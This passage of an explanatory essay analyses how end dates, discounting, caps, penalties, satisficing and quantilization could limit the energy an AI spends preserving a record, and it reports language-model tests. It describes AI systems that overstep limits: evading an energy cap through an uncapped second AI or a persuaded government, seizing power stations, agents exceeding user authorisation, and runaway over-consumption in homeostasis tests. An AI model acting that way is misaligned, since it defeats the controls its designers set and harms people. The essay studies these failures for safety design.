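An AI could also pursue a goal without maximising anything. The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for choosing the first option that is good enough, which is how people usually make decisions. An AI that worked this way might accept ten vaults with a 1 percent risk and never consider an eleventh. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* assumes that some real systems could have preferences this easy to satisfy. It suggests that developers might satisfy an AI's drive to score well so that it can concentrate on helping with safety research.

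Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of their supplement, that even a lazy AI may not be safe. A lazy person might well create a tireless servant if they could, since the servant would then do all the work. Likewise, an AI that looks for the easiest way to get its job done might build a second AI that works much harder. That second AI might pursue its goal as far as it could, even if the first used little energy itself.

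How serious this problem is depends partly on the object being preserved. Sealing a glass plate in rock takes less effort than designing a system to guard it, so an AI that minimizes its own effort would probably seal the plate and stop. If the record were in DRAM, the AI would have to arrange for continuing power, monitoring and repair, so it would have much more reason to hand the task to an AI that works harder.

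## Which limits on a preservation goal limit the energy it calls for?

Designers could limit a preservation goal in several ways, which we can test on the vaults from the earlier estimate. Each vault takes 10¹² joules to build and lasts 10,000 years on average, and the record survives as long as at least one vault remains.

### End dates, tolerances and probabilities

An end date shortens the time in which anything can go wrong. Keeping the chance of losing every copy to 1 percent takes ten vaults over 10,000 years, but only one over 100 years. A maximising AI would still build more than one for the shorter period, because a second vault would cut the risk to 0.01 percent and a third to one in a million.

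An end date puts some energy out of reach, because nothing travels faster than light. An AI with a deadline of one year can't use any star except the Sun, since the next nearest is more than four light years away. But the Sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year, enough for 10²² vaults.

Designers can also shorten the period over which the AI plans, whatever its goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, in which developers never adjust a system based on outcomes beyond a set time. It cites experiments in which language-model agents trained this way, with approval as feedback, avoided forms of cheating that take several steps. An AI trained like this might never start collecting energy for later centuries, but it might also neglect slow decay.

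A wider tolerance reduces the minimum energy needed. If it is 10 °C outside, keeping a room at 15 °C takes half the power of keeping it at 20 °C, and no heating is needed if 10 °C is acceptable. For the trillion-bit record, an error-correcting code that can restore one lost bit in 100,000 lowers the barrier needed from 79 to 59 kT per bit. This saves only about 10⁻⁷ joules for the whole plate, because protecting it against heat already took so little energy. A fire or theft could still remove far more bits than the code can restore.

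A required probability below 1 does give the AI a point at which to stop:

| Required chance of surviving 10,000 years | Vaults, approximately | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 2 × 10¹² J |
| 90% | 5 | 5 × 10¹² J |
| 99% | 10 | 10¹³ J |
| 99.9% | 15 | 1.5 × 10¹³ J |
| 99.9999% | 30 | 3 × 10¹³ J |

A target probability limits the AI's energy use only if the AI can reach it. It can't reach 99 percent against an attacker who always matches its resources, as in the earlier model of conflict. The designers have to decide in advance what it should do in that case. If it has to get as close to the target as it can, it is a maximiser again, but if it has to report failure and stop, its energy use stays finite.

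### Discounting: an illustration

Economists usually value a future benefit less than a present one, and an AI could do the same. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how this would affect the energy the AI uses.

Suppose that holding a state is worth one unit a year. With a discount rate r, a unit received in t years counts as exp(−rt) today. If the hazard rate is h, the state lasts that long with probability exp(−ht). Adding up over all future time gives a value of

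∫exp(−(r + h)t)dt = 1/(r + h)

Protection B lowers the hazard rate as an energy barrier does, so h = h₀ exp(−B), and each unit of B costs c. The AI chooses B to make 1/(r + h) − cB as large as possible. A small extra amount of protection dB lowers the hazard rate by h dB, which raises the value by h dB/(r + h)². The AI should stop when this gain has fallen to the cost, c dB. The best hazard rate therefore satisfies

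h = c(r + h)²

When r is small, h is much smaller still, and the solution is close to h = cr². The table takes h₀ = 0.1 per year and c = 1:

| Discount rate per year | Best hazard rate per year | Protection B | Mean life of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 2.1 | 79 years |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 6.9 | 9,800 years |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 1 million years |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 16.1 | 100 million years |
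| 0 | None | No finite amount is best | – |

At a discount rate of 1 percent, the AI uses 6.9 units, equal to the value the state provides in about seven years. Each tenfold cut in the discount rate adds 4.6 to B. With no discounting, the state's value is exp(B)/h₀, which always grows faster than the resources required, so adding protection is always worthwhile.

The discount rate limits how much energy the AI uses only if the AI also values other uses of that energy. If it has no other use for the energy, c is zero, and even an AI that discounts steeply prefers a lower hazard rate to a higher one. When c is positive, the limit arises because discounting keeps the state's total value below 1/r, so the last small reductions in the hazard rate are worth less than the energy they require.

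Spending also depends on how well protection works. Suppose an attacker tries once every ten years and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + d), where d is the defender's resources as a multiple of the attacker's. If each unit of d requires 1 unit of spending, the best d is about 21 at a discount rate r of 0.01 and 215 at 0.001. Spending against this attacker grows roughly in proportion to 1/r, whereas spending on barriers grows with the logarithm of 1/r.

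A drawback of discounting is that the AI would do very little to prevent the loss of the record in the distant future. At 1 percent a year, losing it in 1,000 years counts about 1/22,000 as much as losing it today.

### Caps and penalties

A goal can limit energy use directly by capping the total the AI may use, for example at 10¹³ joules. This suits a job that ends. At the 30 watts estimated earlier for the instruments and the mostly idle AI, 10¹³ joules would last about 10,600 years. A cap on power, such as 100 watts, never runs out, but it lets the total grow for as long as the AI runs.

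Either cap needs a rule for whose energy counts. The AI could persuade a government to build vaults, or set up a second AI without a cap, and hardly change its own consumption. An AI that maximises the record's survival within a cap has a reason to look for such gaps, because energy that doesn't count towards the cap still protects the record.

The AI may also exceed the cap. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents based on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, do only what a user has authorised. Each agent attempted the same tasks four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it generally did so in about 83 to 86 percent of attempts, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the overstepping. The figure for Llama 4 Maverick works out at about 44 percent, but that model rarely finished its tasks. The experiment concerned permissions,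 and agents might treat an energy cap differently. A fuse or a small fuel tank enforces a cap even if the AI doesn't respect it, unless the AI can find another supply.

A penalty on side effects lowers the AI's score for changes it makes to the rest of the world. Suppose the score is the record's chance of survival, minus 0.001 for each vault. The thirteenth vault raises the chance of survival by 0.0015 and the fourteenth by 0.0009, so the AI stops at thirteen. With a penalty a thousand times smaller, it stops at 28. The penalty works like the cost c in the discounting example. Because each vault adds much less than the one before, even a weak penalty limits how many the AI builds.

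Deciding which changes to penalise is harder. If the AI loses points for any difference from today's world, it also loses points when other people change things, so it gains by stopping them. It would then be trying to preserve nearly everything, which could take far more energy than preserving one record. The designers can avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened without the AI, but then saving the record from decay counts as a side effect unless they exempt it.

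Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed another penalty, called attainable utility preservation, for actions that change how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals. Energy is useful for almost any goal, so the penalty would discourage the AI from stockpiling energy even before it used any.

### Why "enough" is hard to specify

A satisficing AI, which accepts any plan that is good enough, may still need a cap or penalty on energy, because "good enough" sets only a lower limit on success. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes one with a target of nine paperclips on average. It meets that target once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten, and it doesn't go on counting them. For a preservation goal, ten vaults would give the record a 99 percent chance of surviving, and so might taking over every power station on Earth to defend it. A plain satisficer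 has no reason to prefer the vaults. Designers could tell it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the least energy, but they would again have to specify whose energy counts.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. If detailed planning is hard and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximiser is the easier way for the satisficer to reach its target.

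A reader of the post gave the example of a game-show contestant who wants at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. She can raise it to nine only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, so that she refuses the nine and gets ten.

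Another reader disagreed and proposed a score that falls to zero above a certain number of paperclips, so that an ordinary maximiser would make too many and score zero. Armstrong replied that an agent with such a score is already a maximiser with a bounded score, and in the end they disagreed mainly about what to call such an agent.

The wording of the target also matters. If an AI's target is an average of ten surviving copies, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million copies meets it, even though the record would almost certainly disappear. A target for the probability that at least one copy survives rules out this gamble.

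An AI that isn't sure whether the record is intact may have to keep checking. Suppose it must always be at least 99 percent sure that a vault is still standing. With a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, its confidence falls to 99 percent a century after each inspection, so it has to look again then. Reading the plate once a century, indefinitely, takes an average of only 16 microwatts, not counting replacement of the instrument.

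If the AI thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a fault shared by its sensors is hiding the loss of the plate, no reading from those sensors can make it 99 percent confident that the plate is intact. It would therefore have a reason to keep building new kinds of sensor. Designers can avoid this by specifying a procedure, such as reading the plate once a century and correcting any errors, instead of a level of confidence.

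Armstrong points out that an AI required never to let its estimated chance of success fall below a threshold could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as the estimate was high enough, since no later evidence could then lower it.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

A quantilizer is an AI that picks at random from a set of fairly good plans, without looking for the best one. Its designers supply a base distribution, which gives the probability that, for example, a competent archivist would choose each plan. The AI then does the following:

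1. It ranks the plans by expected score.
2. It keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a single formula for this, which also divides the probability among plans that tie at the cut-off.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The same factor limits the average energy use:

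average for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average for the base distribution

If archivists' plans use 10¹³ joules on average and q is 0.1, the quantilizer uses at most 10¹⁴ joules on average. If one archivist in a million would seize a power station, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000 choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, whereas searching as hard as possible for the highest-scoring apple might leave only bad ones.

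The guarantee weakens if the AI chooses often. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking an extreme plan each year, it has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one over 10,000 years. It could avoid this by choosing a single plan for the whole period, but people rarely make plans that long, so there is little ordinary behaviour to base the distribution on.

*Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from. The designers also have to choose the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats the threshold of its quantilizing agent as given, and asks whether an agent could learn to set it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* questions whether weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and so makes the agent much less capable. This loss of capability matters less for preserving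 a glass plate, since an ordinary plan for burying one is already good.

Random choice isn't a safeguard in itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many ways of making decisions, not just maximising a reward, lead to power-seeking. The base distribution limits a quantilizer's energy use, so if most of the plans in it involve seizing energy, the quantilizer will probably do so too.

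*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that has to meet targets on several measures on average. Designers could set one target for survival and another for energy. The agent could meet the energy target on average and still occasionally follow a plan that uses an enormous amount, so designers would also need to limit the energy any single plan could use.

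### Goals that penalise too much as well as too little

A homeostatic goal, modelled on how a body regulates its temperature, sets a range and lowers the score above or below it. A range on the number of vaults or the energy used works like a cap, but a range on only the thing the AI is preserving limits very little. An AI that maximises the chance of a room staying between 19 and 21 °C gains nothing from making the room hotter, but gains from a spare boiler, a second spare and a guarded fuel depot.

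*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) considers an agent that must maintain its own homeostasis for as long as possible in an open-ended environment. One proposed strategy is for the agent to gain as much control as it can over everything that affects its condition. According to the paper, an agent planning for the short term will generally act differently from one planning for the long term. A homeostatic goal therefore also needs a limit on energy, a short horizon or an acceptable risk of failure.

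### Tests on language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, can follow homeostatic goals. At each step, the model saw the level of one or two variables, chose how much to consume to raise them, and received a reward that fell if a level was too far above or below its target. Random changes also pushed the levels up and down. If a level was too high, the model only had to consume nothing and wait. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps for each task.

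With one variable, both models mostly succeeded. With two, both models sometimes drove one variable far above its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to consume more and more of the second resource:

| Step | Amount consumed | Level above the target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

In a related task, each extra unit collected for a goal earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to divide the effort between two goals. Both models often put all their effort into one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort almost evenly at first, but from the eighth step on, it nearly always gave all ten units to the first goal. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

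Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and published examples rather than failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different steps and affect different variables. They also report that models usually don't recover after such a failure. Ten runs would give only a rough rate in any case, since a model that never failed in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

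The cause is unclear. A model may increasingly copy its own recent actions and lose track of the instructions. A later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. A full context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) doesn't explain the failures, because the models had plenty of room left. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar result from Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, with no clear link to when its context window filled up.

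These experiments are weak evidence about physical resource use. The simulated food was unlimited, consuming more of it took no effort, and the models had no way to acquire energy or defend a supply. The models also lowered their reward by going over the target, whereas the argument for resource-seeking concerns an AI that takes more because more helps it succeed. The results do suggest that stating an upper limit in the instructions may not be enough to keep a model within it over a long run. More capable models have since replaced both of those tested and may behave differently.

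### Building something durable or guarding it

Whether the AI should build the vaults and switch itself off, or stay on to rebuild lost ones, also depends on how long the record has to last. Suppose a guarding AI inspects the vaults every ten years, copies the record from a surviving vault if one has gone, and uses 30 watts for its instruments and itself. Rebuilding adds about 3 watts per vault on average. The energy needed for at least a 99 percent chance of survival is then:

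| Time to last | Build and stop | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 vault, 10¹² J | 2 vaults, 2 × 10¹² J |
| 10,000 years | 10 vaults, 10¹³ J | 2 vaults, 1.3 × 10¹³ J |
| 100,000 years | 100,000 vaults, 10¹⁷ J | 2 vaults, 1.2 × 10¹⁴ J |
| 1 million years | More vaults than the Galaxy has matter for | 3 vaults, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ J |

Building the vaults and then stopping takes less energy than guarding them for periods up to about the mean life of a vault. For much longer periods, guarding takes far less, because the AI replaces each vault as it fails instead of building all the spares at the start. If the goal has no end date, guarding never ends, although it takes less than 40 watts for the first million years. These figures cover only independent local disasters and assume that the guard never damages the record or attracts an attacker.

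Sturdier vaults extend the range over which building a vault and leaving it unguarded is the better choice. A vault in stable rock with a mean life of ten million years would have a 99 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years without a guard. It would save energy even if it took a hundred times as much energy to build as an ordinary vault.
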